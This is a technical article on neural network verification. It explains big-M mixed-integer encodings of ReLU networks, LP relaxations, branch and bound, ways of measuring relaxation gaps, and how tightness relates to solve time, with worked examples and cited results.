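# Tightness of linear relaxations and solve time in neural network verification

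## Verification as a mixed-integer program solved by branch and bound

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a specified set, not just those tested, or finding a counterexample, an input on which it misbehaves. One standard exact approach writes the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables may take only the values 0 and 1. A solver searches over the 0/1 choices and skips most of them by solving easier linear programs whose optimal values bound that of the original problem. The closer such a linear program is to the original problem, the tighter it is. A tighter program often lets the solver discard more of the search and finish sooner, but in some measured cases it makes no difference or slows the solver down, depending on how the solver uses the bound.

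### The verification problem

Most studies work with image classifiers, which compute one score per label and predict the label with the highest score. If a network correctly assigns an image x₀ to label i and each pixel may change by at most ε, the allowed inputs form a box around x₀. The network is robust at x₀ if label i keeps the highest score everywhere in the box. For a rival label j, the margin f_i(x) − f_j(x) is the true label's score minus the rival's. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) state the task as minimising the margin over the box and checking that the minimum is not negative.

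The same form covers many properties besides robustness. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) converts any linear inequality on the outputs to this form by adding a final layer with a single neuron, whose weights and bias are the coefficients of the inequality. The property holds if this neuron's output is positive on the whole input set. Conditions joined by "and" or "or" need a few more layers that compute maxima. From here on, "margin" means that single output.

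Verification depends only on the sign of the minimum margin. The property holds for every allowed input if the minimum is positive, and the minimising input is a counterexample if it is negative. A lower bound of 0.01 therefore proves a property whose true minimum margin is 5, and an input with margin −0.01 refutes a property even when much worse inputs exist. The same mathematics is also used when a network replaces a computationally intensive simulation, but there an engineer wants the actual optimum. Tsay (2026), who studies this second use in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, points out that a verifier can often finish without finding the worst-case perturbation. Solve times from one setting therefore may not carry over to the other.

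The difficulty comes from the activation function. In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the pre-activation s, and outputs max(0, s). The neuron is active when s is positive and inactive when s is negative. Fixing the state of every neuron reduces the network to one affine function, which a linear program can minimise easily. But N neurons allow up to 2^N combinations of states, and the verification problem is NP-complete (Swisa and Katz, 2025, *Learning to Split*).

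### The big-M encoding of a ReLU

Write y for the output of one neuron, and suppose that l ≤ s ≤ u holds for every allowed network input, with l negative and u positive. The numbers l and u are the neuron's pre-activation bounds. The standard encoding adds one binary variable z, which is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ s
- y ≤ u·z
- y ≤ s − l·(1 − z)

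The first two inequalities keep y on or above both pieces of the ReLU, and the last two force it onto one of them. When z = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, which together with the first forces y = 0, and the second then requires s ≤ 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ s − l, which always holds here because s is never below l. When z = 1, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ s, which together with the second forces y = s, and the first then requires s ≥ 0. The third becomes y ≤ u, which is redundant because s never exceeds u. Each of the last two inequalities contains a constant just large enough to make it redundant when the binary variable switches it off. Optimisers traditionally write such a constant as M, hence the name big-M encoding.

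*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states as a theorem that, with valid bounds, a pair (s, y) satisfies the constraints for some binary z exactly when y = max(0, s) and s lies between its bounds. Encoding every neuron this way and adding the linear equations between layers gives a program that describes the whole network without error. The bounds must be valid. If s can reach 4 but the program uses u = 3, the constraints exclude some allowed inputs, and the solver may "prove" a false property.

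The standard mixed-integer verifier comes from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017). Several earlier programs had used one symmetric constant per neuron, the larger of −l and u, in place of both bounds. Tjeng and colleagues kept the two bounds separate and computed them for the box around each image. On a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, their verifier found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest robust. On a network with 107,496 ReLUs, trained to resist perturbations, it reached its 1,200-second limit on only 0.31% of the samples.

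### The LP relaxation

The LP relaxation replaces the condition that z is 0 or 1, which a linear program cannot express, with 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 for every neuron. It allows every true behaviour of the network and some false ones, so its minimum margin is at most the true minimum. If the relaxation's minimum is positive, the property holds.

The false behaviours of a single neuron have a simple shape. For a given s, the relaxation allows y to rise to the smaller of u·z and s − l·(1 − z), with z free to take whichever fractional value suits it best. The first expression grows with z and the second shrinks, so the highest y occurs where they meet, at z = (s − l)/(u − l). There

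y = u·(s − l)/(u − l).

This is a straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s, it encloses a triangle. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) prove directly that the relaxed big-M constraints describe exactly this triangle.

The relaxation's error is largest at s = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxed output can reach −lu/(u − l). This maximum is 0.75 when l = −1 and u = 3, and 1.5 when l = −2 and u = 6. Doubling both bounds doubles the possible error, and later layers take the inflated output as input.

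Given only the bounds on s, no smaller convex region contains the ReLU. But s is a weighted sum of other neurons' outputs, and Tjeng and colleagues observed that bounds on those individual outputs allow further valid inequalities. Tighter encodings build on this observation.

### Stable and unstable neurons

The encoding assumes that l < 0 < u. A neuron with such bounds is called unstable. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active for every allowed input, and the linear equation y = s replaces the four inequalities. If u ≤ 0, its output is always 0. In both cases the neuron is called stable and needs no binary variable.

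Narrower bounds therefore shrink the constants in the last two inequalities, which makes the triangle smaller. Raising l from −1 to −0.5 while u stays at 3 cuts the largest error from 0.75 to about 0.43, and raising l to 0 removes both the error and the binary variable. Loose bounds in one layer also produce looser bounds in the next. Verifiers obtain the bounds by methods that range from simple interval arithmetic to solving an optimisation problem for each neuron.

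The number of unstable neurons affects verification time, as shown by two networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified. Both have the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs. One was trained to minimise a provable bound on the worst-case loss, and the other was trained on adversarial examples. The first had about 121 unstable neurons on average and took a mean of 3.52 seconds per image to verify, while the second had about 546 and took 135.74 seconds.

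The binary variables account for only part of that difference. The verifier could also rule out more than twice as many rival labels in advance for the first network, which left less to prove. The number of unstable neurons is a less reliable predictor of solve time across architectures. A larger convolutional network with 312 unstable neurons took 46 seconds per image, while a small fully connected network with 298 took 312 seconds. The total number of ReLUs is an even worse predictor, since the larger network had 48,064 and the small one had 500.

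### Branch and bound

A negative bound from the relaxation is inconclusive, because the true minimum may be negative or the relaxation may merely be loose. Branch and bound resolves this by splitting the problem. It picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one with z = 0 and s ≤ 0, the other with z = 1 and s ≥ 0. Both subproblems encode that neuron exactly. The relaxation of each subproblem is at least as tight as before, and each gets its own lower bound. The subproblems form a tree whose members are called nodes, with the original problem as the root.

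A small network shows the procedure at work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

- a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Let the margin be 2.5 − a − b. Both pre-activation values range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. The sum a + b never exceeds 2, so the true minimum margin is 0.5 and the property holds.

1. **Root.** The relaxation allows a to reach (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and b to reach (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Their sum is x₁ + 2, at most 3, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.5. One optimal solution has the input (1, 0) with a and b both at 1.5. In the real network both neurons output 1 on that input and the margin is +0.5. The supposed counterexample is spurious, and the verifier must branch.
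2. **Neuron a inactive.** Now a = 0, and b can reach at most 2. The bound is +0.5. No input in this subproblem can violate the property, and the verifier discards the node.
3. **Neuron a active.** Here a = x₁ + x₂ exactly, but b is still relaxed. At the input (1, 1) the relaxation permits a = 2 and b = 1, so the bound remains at −0.5. The branch has gained nothing on this side, and the verifier splits again, on b.
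4. **Both neurons active.** The sum a + b equals 2x₁, at most 2. The bound is +0.5, and the node goes.
5. **Neuron a active, neuron b inactive.** The sum equals x₁ + x₂, again at most 2. The bound is +0.5, no open node remains, and the property is proved.

The search visited five of the seven nodes in the full tree for two unstable neurons, because the verifier never split the node in which a is inactive. The relaxation is exact once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, so the search must end, but with N unstable neurons it may have to visit up to 2^N leaves.

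Discarding a node when its bound passes zero is specific to verification. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe it as a simplification of the general algorithm. A solver looking for the exact minimum discards a node only when the node's bound shows that it cannot improve on the best value found so far. A verifier sets this value to zero from the start and stops as soon as it finds an input with a negative margin.

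Changing the constant 2.5 in the example shifts every margin and every bound by the same amount but does not change how loose the relaxation is.

| Constant in the margin | True minimum | Bound at the root | Nodes to decide the sign | Nodes to find the exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

With 3.5, the root bound is positive. With 1.5, the property is false, and the verifier detects this at the root by running the relaxation's solution through the real network. The relaxation underestimates the minimum by exactly 1 in all three rows, but the verifier needs to branch only in the middle row.

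Shrinking the input box can remove the need for search. If x₁ is restricted to [0.5, 1] and x₂ to [−0.5, 0.5], neither pre-activation value can be negative. Both neurons are then stable, so the program contains no binary variables and the root bound equals the true minimum.

When a property is false, the search can end well before the tree is complete. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, trace such a run on a network with two hidden layers. The root bound is −2.1, and the solutions at the root and both its children are spurious. Of the four grandchildren, two have bounds of 0.4 and need no further work, and one has a bound of −0.3 with a spurious solution. The last has a bound of −1.4 and yields a real counterexample, which ends the search even though the −0.3 node is still open. Visiting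 the more negative child's subproblems first would have saved two visits. In experiments on MNIST and the CIFAR-10 image dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that ordering nodes this way gave speed-ups of up to 25 and 80 times respectively, with the largest benefit on properties that turned out to be false.

The choice of neuron to split on also matters. In a two-neuron example by Swisa and Katz, the pre-activation values are 2x₁ and x₁ − x₂, with x₂ never negative. Making the first neuron inactive forces x₁ ≤ 0, hence x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, so the second neuron is inactive too and that branch needs no further splits. Making the second neuron inactive requires only x₁ ≤ x₂, which leaves the first undecided. A split removes part of the input region and can stabilise other neurons. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues exploit this systematically in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025). Swisa and Katz trained a program to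 choose the splits in an existing verifier, Marabou, and cut average verification time by 5.88% to 56.20%, depending on the setting.

Solve time depends on how many nodes the solver visits and how long each one takes. In a mixed-integer solver, each node requires solving another linear program. The order of visits and the choice of splits both affect the number of nodes, so the relaxation alone does not determine solve time. A comparison of two relaxations isolates their effect only if the order and splits stay the same, which is hard to ensure in a commercial solver that adapts its choices to the bounds it computes.

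### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it finds a proof or a counterexample in every case. Branch and bound on the exact encoding is both sound and complete. A verifier that solves only the root relaxation is sound but incomplete, because it cannot determine whether the property holds when the bound is negative.

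Stopping early can leave the certified value far below the true one. Tjeng and colleagues computed the smallest pixel change that causes a chosen misclassification and compared it with the largest change that incomplete methods could certify as safe. When they measured the size of a change by the pixel that changed most, the best certified value was less than half the true one.

Under a time limit, the distinction between complete and incomplete verifiers blurs, because a complete verifier that runs out of time also gives no answer. One small network was trained with a method based on semidefinite programming, a stronger kind of convex relaxation that takes more computation. On this network, an incomplete verifier built on the same method certified 372 samples on which the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues timed out. More time does not always help much. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, a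 leading complete verifier, on an MNIST network with only 500 ReLUs. Attacks had shown that at most 90% of the images could be robust. The verifier certified 33% with a limit of 10 seconds per image and 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds. A full mixed-integer encoding also reached 40%, with a limit of 10,000 seconds.

α,β-CROWN does not hand the problem to a mixed-integer solver. According to Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, all the top-performing tools in recent editions of the field's annual competition combine branch and bound with fast bound propagation, which pushes linear bounds through the network layer by layer. Their bounds at each node are often looser than the LP relaxation's but much cheaper to compute, so they can afford to visit many more nodes.

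## How to define the gap between a relaxation and the true optimum

To test whether tightness predicts solve time, researchers need a measure of how loose a relaxation is. Published work includes several such measures, and they can rank the same cases in opposite orders.

### Four measures at the output

Let m be the true minimum margin and r the root bound, the lower bound on the margin that the relaxation gives before any branching. As before, r never exceeds m. Four measures use these quantities:

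- Root gap: m − r
- Relative gap: (m − r) / |m|
- Share of the gap closed, when a second relaxation raises the root bound from r₁ to r₂: (r₂ − r₁) / (m − r₁)
- Distance to threshold: −r if r is negative, and 0 otherwise

The root gap is the relaxation's whole error, in the units of the margin. It does not depend on where zero lies, which is why it was 1 for all three constants in the previous section's two-neuron network, although only one of them required branching. Its size is tied to the scale of the network's output, which is arbitrary. Multiplying the final layer's weights and bias by 10 makes the root gap ten times as large without changing the property or the search tree, so root gaps from differently scaled networks are not comparable.

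The relative gap doesn't depend on scale, but it divides by m, which is often close to zero in verification. If the constant in the two-neuron network falls from 2.5 to 2.01, the true minimum falls from 0.5 to 0.01 and the relative gap rises from 200% to 10,000%, yet the verifier visits the same five nodes. With a constant of exactly 2, the true minimum is 0 and the relative gap is undefined.

Published averages can be very large for this reason. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, computed how far a system steered by a neural network can move in four time steps. For six-layer networks with pre-activation bounds from interval arithmetic, the average relative gap was 2,217,424%. A well-trained controller brings the system back towards its set point, so the true optimum was probably small in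 many cases, which would inflate the ratio. Changes in the ratio are also hard to interpret. For networks with a single wide layer, a better method of computing the bounds cut the average relative gap from 15,089% to 850%, but the average solve time rose from 63 to 76 seconds.

If the property is true, so that m is positive, the relative gap is below 100% exactly when r is positive, which means the relaxation proves the property without branching. Above 100%, a large gap may come from a loose relaxation or just from a small m.

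The share of the gap closed is the fraction of a baseline relaxation's gap that a second relaxation of the same problem removes, so the scale of the objective cancels out. It depends heavily on the baseline, since almost any relaxation closes most of the gap left by a very poor one. It is undefined if the baseline is exact and unstable if the baseline's gap is tiny.

The distance to threshold is how far the bound must rise before the verifier can stop. It stays at 0 once r is positive, which is appropriate because further tightening saves no nodes. Like the root gap, it changes with the scale of the output. It is also misleading when the property is false. In that case m is negative and no valid lower bound can exceed it, so tightening alone cannot decide the property and the verifier has to find a counterexample. With the constant 1.5, the two-neuron network had a distance of 1.5, the largest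 of the three cases, but the verifier needed only one node.

### Two instances under every measure

Suppose instance 1 has a true minimum of 0.1, and relaxations A and B give root bounds of −0.9 and −0.4. Instance 2 has a true minimum of 5 and a root bound of 1.

| | Instance 1, relaxation A | Instance 1, relaxation B | Instance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True minimum margin | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Root bound | −0.9 | −0.4 | 1 |
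| Root gap | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Relative gap | 1,000% | 500% | 80% |
| Share of A's gap closed | baseline | 50% | no second relaxation |
| Distance to threshold | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Share of the gap that must close to avoid branching | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| Needs branching | yes | yes | no |

Instance 2 has the largest root gap, four times the next largest, but it is the tightest by relative gap and by distance to threshold, and it is the only instance that needs no branching. The root gap would be the better guide if the task were to find the exact minimum, as it is when a network stands in for a simulation, because the solver would still have to raise the bound on instance 2 from 1 to 5.

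The relative gap and the distance to threshold agree here, but not always. A third instance with a true minimum of 0.001 and a root bound of −0.05 would have a relative gap of 5,100%, the largest of all, but a distance to threshold of only 0.05, far less than either relaxation leaves on instance 1. You can't tell from either number alone which problem takes longer to solve, because that also depends on how much the bound rises with each branch.

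Relaxation B closes half of A's gap on instance 1, but the verifier still has to branch, because proving the property at the root would require closing 90% of the gap. Conversely, a new relaxation that raised the bound on instance 2 from 1 to 4.9 would close 97.5% of the gap and save no nodes. The choice of baseline has just as large an effect. If interval arithmetic gives a bound of −99.9 on instance 1, then measured from that baseline, A closes 99% of the gap and B closes 99.5%. The difference between A and B is then half a percentage point, compared with 50 percentage points when A is the baseline.

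### The solver's reported gap

A mixed-integer solver such as Gurobi reports a "MIP gap" as it runs, which is the difference between the value of the incumbent (the best feasible solution found so far) and the current lower bound over all open nodes. It is usually given as a percentage of the incumbent's value. Tsay describes the usual stopping rule, in which the solver branches until this gap falls below a tolerance. Any run that reaches optimality therefore ends with a MIP gap near zero, whatever the root gap was.

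During the search, the MIP gap depends on the incumbent as well as the bound. Suppose that at the root of instance 1, under relaxation A, the solver has a bound of −0.9 and an incumbent with a margin of 0.6. The MIP gap is 1.5/0.6, or 250%. If the solver then finds the true minimum of 0.1, the MIP gap rises to 1,000%, even though the solver has made progress and the bound is unchanged.

A small MIP gap is also a stricter target than verification requires. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) counted the verification runs that reached a MIP gap below 1%. Instance 2 would fail that criterion at the root, where its gap is 80%, although its positive bound already proves the property. Some set-ups produce no useful MIP gap. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*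 (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) set Gurobi's cutoff to 0, so that the solver discards any node with a bound above zero. When the property is true, no solution passes the cutoff, so the solver has no incumbent to compare with its bound.

### Before or after presolve and cuts

Before its first branch, a solver simplifies the program in a step called presolve, for example by narrowing variable bounds and fixing binary variables. It then adds cuts, which are linear inequalities that remove fractional solutions without removing any valid ones. Both steps can raise the lower bound, so "the bound at the root" may mean the bound from the plain LP relaxation, from the relaxation after presolve, or from the relaxation after cuts.

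Unless otherwise stated, "root bound" means the value of the plain LP relaxation, before presolve and cuts. This value depends only on the encoding and its pre-activation bounds, and anyone can reproduce it by solving the relaxation as a linear program. The bound after cuts depends on the solver's version and settings, but the search starts from it. Two encodings can have different plain relaxations but almost the same bound after cuts, in which case the tighter encoding barely improves the search's starting bound.

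One group of networks in Tsay's experiments had two hidden layers of 25 neurons each and approximated the Himmelblau function, a standard test problem in optimisation. Their LP relaxation gap averaged 0.64, yet Gurobi found the minimum and proved it optimal at the first node, in 0.04 seconds on average. Presolve and cuts presumably closed the gap before any branching.

### Measures inside the network

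Some studies measure looseness at the hidden neurons instead of the output, sometimes because they have no choice. In another experiment, Sosnin and Tsay looked for the largest difference between a neural network controller and the conventional controller it imitates. The LP relaxation of that problem is unbounded, so every method has an infinite root gap. They instead compared the methods by the average width of the bounds on the network's output. For the six-layer networks, this width ranged from 130.29 with interval arithmetic to 22.78 with exact bounds.

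The width of a neuron's pre-activation bounds is u − l. It is easy to compute and shows how looseness accumulates. Tsay derives that, with interval arithmetic, a neuron's width is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, so widths compound from layer to layer.

The width of a neuron's bounds does not show where zero lies relative to them. Bounds of 1 and 100 make a neuron stable, while bounds of −0.1 and 0.1 leave it unstable. The relaxation's error also varies greatly among unstable neurons whose bounds are equally wide. The relaxed output can exceed the true output by as much as 1 with bounds of −2 and 2, but by at most 0.0975 with bounds of −0.1 and 3.9.

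Tsay's "distance to stability" handles such cases better. For an unstable neuron, it is the smaller of −l and u, which is the smallest change in one bound that would make the neuron stable. For a stable neuron, it is zero. The two unstable neurons of width 4 have distances of 2 and 0.1. The relaxation's largest error at a neuron, −lu/(u − l), is always between half this distance and the full distance, so the distance is a reasonable proxy for the error.

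The number of unstable neurons gives the number of binary variables but is a poor measure of how loose the relaxation is. Two groups of Tsay's five-layer networks for the Himmelblau function each averaged 125 unstable neurons, but their average LP gaps were 350.81 and 0.01.

Badilla and colleagues compare bounds on individual neurons with a measure they call relative bound tightness:

|B̂ − B| / (|B| + 10⁻¹⁰)

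Here B̂ is the bound from a linear relaxation and B is the bound from the corresponding mixed-integer program. The measure is 0 when the two bounds are equal. On networks that classify handwritten digits, the worst value was about 1, in a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each, so the relaxed bound was about twice the mixed-integer one. The measure grew exponentially from layer to layer.

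The tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero but not extreme values. If B is 0 and B̂ is 0.1, the result is a billion. If B is 10 and B̂ is 12, the result is 0.2, although the absolute error is twenty times as large. The measure can also understate looseness, because each mixed-integer program had a one-hour limit. When a run did not finish, Badilla and colleagues set B to the best bound the solver had proved so far, which is itself loose.

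None of these measures account for how much a neuron affects the margin. An unstable neuron with wide bounds does little harm if its output has almost no effect on the property. All rival labels of an image also share the same pre-activation bounds, even though the root bound can be positive for one rival and far below zero for another.

### The gap at one input and over the whole region

The root gap compares two minima over the whole input region, and these may occur at different inputs. Tsay also defines a pointwise gap and uses it as a training penalty. At an input x, this gap is f(x) − V(x), where f(x) is the network's true margin and V(x) is the lowest margin the relaxation allows with the input fixed at x. The pre-activation bounds are still those computed for the whole region.

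The two kinds of gap are related. Let x* be the input with the lowest true margin and x° the input with the lowest relaxed margin. Then

f(x*) − V(x*) ≤ m − r ≤ f(x°) − V(x°).

The left inequality holds because f(x*) = m and r is the lowest value of V. The right one holds because V(x°) = r and f(x°) is at least m. So the whole-region gap lies between the pointwise gaps at x* and x°. Pointwise gaps at other inputs, or their average, do not constrain it in this way.

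In the two-neuron network, the whole-region gap is 1. The pointwise gap is also 1 at the true minimisers, but it is 2 at the centre of the input box and averages 4/3 over the box. The two measures differ more sharply for a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x). The true minimum is 0.5, reached at both ends of the interval. Under the relaxation, the two neurons' outputs can sum to 1 at every input, so V(x) is 0.5 everywhere. The whole-region gap is therefore 0 and the property needs no branching, but the pointwise gap is 1 at x = 0 and averages 0.5 over the interval.

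This result holds because the optimal value of a linear program is a convex function of the fixed input. V is therefore always a convex function that lies on or below f. If f is not convex, V cannot equal f everywhere, however tight the relaxation. The root bound only requires V to have the same minimum as f, which is still possible.

Conversely, the average pointwise gap can be small while the whole-region gap is large, because a sample of inputs may miss a small corner of the region where the relaxation is very loose. Tsay expects that reducing pointwise gaps at many training points will usually tighten the relaxation over the whole region, but notes that this is not guaranteed.

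### When the true optimum is unknown

The first three measures at the output require m, which is hardest to compute on the problems of most interest. Even a successful verification run may not provide it, because a verifier stops once it has determined the sign of m. Computing the root gap can therefore require a second, longer run that solves the problem to optimality.

When that run takes too much compute, m can still be bounded from both sides. The margin at any real input is an upper limit p, since the true minimum cannot exceed it. Adversarial attacks search for inputs with a low margin, so they can supply p with little compute. Any valid bound q from an unfinished search is a lower limit. The root gap then lies between q − r and p − r.

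For example, suppose an attack on instance 1 finds an input with a margin of 0.3, and an unfinished search has proved a lower bound of −0.1. The root gap of relaxation A is then between 0.8 and 1.2 (the true value is 1.0), and B closes between 42% and 62.5% of it (the true value is 50%). Some comparisons do not require the true minimum m, such as how much B raises the bound (0.5) or cuts the distance to the threshold (from 0.9 to 0.4). Dropping the instances with unknown m would be simpler, but it would leave a sample of easier problems.

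Using p in place of m is common but overstates the gap, because the measured difference p − r is the sum of p − m, the error from the attack not finding the worst input, and m − r, the error from the relaxation.

### The convex relaxation barrier

The largest study of this kind is *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019). They showed that many seemingly different verifiers relax each activation function separately, and that none of these can give a better bound than the tightest relaxation of that type. For ReLU networks, this is the triangle relaxation with the best pre-activation bounds that the same relaxation can supply. They also proved that the dual problem, in which a solver maximises a lower bound directly, has the same optimal value, so solving it instead does not improve the bound.

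They then computed this best value to measure how far practical methods fell short of it. This required solving linear programs for the upper and lower bounds of every hidden neuron, and then one more for each rival label. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. For comparison, they chose a fast method by Wong and Kolter, which sets the dual variables by a simple rule instead of solving each program exactly.

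One experiment measured robust error, the percentage of test images for which some allowed change causes a misclassification. An attack gives a lower limit, and the percentage of images that a relaxation cannot certify gives an upper limit. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on adversarial examples and tested with pixel changes of up to 0.1, the attack gave a lower limit of 15.86%. The fast method gave an upper limit of 71.34%, and the best relaxation lowered this only to 61.59%.

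In the other experiment, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest pixel change that each method could certify as safe. This radius, measured in units of the input, is where the relaxation's root bound crosses zero. They expressed the gap as (ε_attack − ε_relaxation)/ε_attack, where ε_attack is the smallest change at which the attack succeeds. This value always lies between 0% and 100%, whereas the relative gap can grow without bound. On digit classifiers trained normally or on adversarial examples, ε_attack was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. For one small convolutional network with normal training, the best relaxation reduced the median gap from 69% to 61%.

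This second experiment covered only ten images per dataset, and its search for the certified radius stopped at a precision of 5% of the fast method's radius, so it could miss small improvements. For one network, the fast method certified an average radius of 0.15317 and the best relaxation 0.16083, which is exactly 5% more. An error of this size would not change the finding that a large gap remained.

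The robust-error experiment partly shows how much of that gap is due to the relaxation, because Salman and colleagues also ran the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. This verifier always finished on the networks trained to minimise a provable bound on the worst-case loss, so the exact error is known for those networks. For them, the table splits the difference between the attack and the best relaxation at the exact error, in percentage points.

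| Largest pixel change | Attack | Exact error | Best relaxation | Due to the attack | Due to the relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 1.06 | 2.79 |
| 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 2.48 | 1.17 |
| 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 2.56 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 1.32 | 0.45 |

In three of the four rows, the attack accounts for most of the difference between the attack and the best relaxation. The relaxation contributes much more for the network trained on adversarial examples. For that network, the exact verifier hit its one-hour limit on some images and could only bound the robust error between 16.25% and 34.37%. Even so, at least 27 of the 46 percentage points of difference must come from the relaxation.

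The study shows that optimising this type of relaxation to its limit leaves many images uncertified, but it does not measure how long an exact verifier would take. Salman and colleagues set aside methods that combine relaxation with branching, and robust error depends only on whether each image's root bound is positive. An exact verifier might need anywhere from a few nodes to millions to resolve an uncertified image.

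Besides the error at each unstable neuron and its growth from layer to layer, they attributed the remaining looseness to the relaxation letting the neurons in a layer take any combination of values within their separate bounds.

Later work has reached the barrier with less computation and has also found tighter bounds than it allows. α-CROWN, which adjusts linear bounds by gradient descent, matches the barrier in theory when it converges fully. Zhao and colleagues computed α-CROWN bounds in about five seconds per instance on a graphics processor, for digit classifiers with 256 neurons in each hidden layer. They passed the barrier by solving small mixed-integer programs for the neurons' bounds, and argued that any tighter procedure must explicitly account for the binary variables.

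That conclusion is too strong, because Salman and colleagues had already pointed to relaxations outside their framework that need no branching. These include semidefinite programs and relaxations that treat a ReLU together with the weighted sum feeding it. Sosnin and Tsay tested an encoding of the second kind, which splits the weighted sum into parts. In their six-layer networks, the average output width was 33.37 with the standard big-M relaxation, 26.52 with this encoding, and 22.78 with exact bounds. The encoding therefore removed about 65% of the big-M relaxation's excess width using only linear programs.

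### Averages and what to report

When raw root bounds are averaged over a benchmark, a few very loose bounds can hide the results on most instances. Suppose relaxation P gives a bound of −0.5 on nine instances and −5,000 on a tenth, while relaxation Q gives −2 on the nine and −50 on the tenth. On nine of the ten instances, Q's bound is four times as far from zero as P's, and the medians, −2 for Q and −0.5 for P, reflect this. The averages are −6.8 for Q and −500.45 for P, which makes Q look more than seventy times better because of a single instance.

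Published averages can be distorted in the same way. Two of the methods that Zhao and colleagues compared had average LP bounds of −0.64 and −24.77 over 85 instances, yet the method with the worse average verified 80 instances and the other verified 79. A single instance on which the second method's bound was about 2,050 lower could account for the whole difference in averages. One true minimum near zero can likewise distort an average of relative gaps. The geometric mean, the usual remedy for skewed data, does not work for root bounds because they can be negative.

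A study that aims to explain verification time should publish the root bound for every instance, along with the true minimum or known limits on it. Its summary should start with how many instances each relaxation proves at the root. For the true properties left unproven, the median and quartiles of the distance to threshold are more informative than the mean. False properties need a separate table. Comparisons between relaxations should use differences on the same instance and the same output scale. If the study also reports the share of the gap closed, it should name the baseline and give the share needed for the bound to reach zero.

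The study should also state the source of the pre-activation bounds and give the root bound both before presolve and after cuts. If two encodings differ only in the bound before presolve, the solver's presolve and cuts already remove the difference. Bound widths and counts of unstable neurons are worth adding because they help explain why the root bound changed, but they cannot replace it.

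## What theory says about tightness, tree size and total time

A tighter relaxation never produces a larger search tree than a looser one if the verifier makes the same branching choices with both. Most verifiers do not, because they use the relaxation to choose the next split. A smaller tree can also take longer to search if each node takes more time. Simple models of branch and bound show when the smaller tree saves more time than the slower nodes add.

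### The containment guarantee

Suppose a verifier proves the same true property twice, once with relaxation P and once with relaxation Q, under three conditions:

1. At every node, Q's lower bound on the margin is at least as high as P's.
2. The choice of neuron to split at a node depends only on the splits that led to that node.
3. In both runs, the verifier discards a node if its bound is positive and splits it otherwise.

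Every node in Q's tree is then also in P's tree. The proof is by induction from the root, which is in both trees. Let v be any other node in Q's tree, and suppose its parent u is also in P's tree. The verifier split u in the run with Q, so Q's bound at u was not positive. P's bound at u is no higher, so the verifier also split u in the run with P. By condition 2, it split the same neuron both times, so v is in P's tree too.

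If each relaxation is a fixed set of linear constraints, condition 1 needs checking only at the root. *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Dey, Dubey and Molinaro, 2021) proves that when Q's feasible region lies inside P's, adding the same branching constraints to both keeps it inside. Root cuts therefore satisfy the condition. It may fail in verifiers that recompute pre-activation bounds during the search, because a relaxation with tight bounds computed once at the root can become looser than one with cruder bounds that the verifier updates after every split.

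Condition 3 suits verification, where the threshold stays at zero. In a general solver, the threshold moves during the run.

The guarantee does not extend to false properties, because the search ends at the first real counterexample and the verifier may find one sooner with a looser relaxation. Suppose the network has one input x, with a true margin of 0.5 at x = −1 and −0.1 at x = 1. At these two inputs, the lowest margins are −1.5 and −2 under P and −0.5 and −0.2 under Q, and both vary linearly in between. Q is tighter everywhere. But P's minimum is at x = 1, a real counterexample, so the verifier finishes at the root. Q's minimum is at x = −1, where the property holds, so the verifier has to branch.

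### Branching rules that depend on the relaxation

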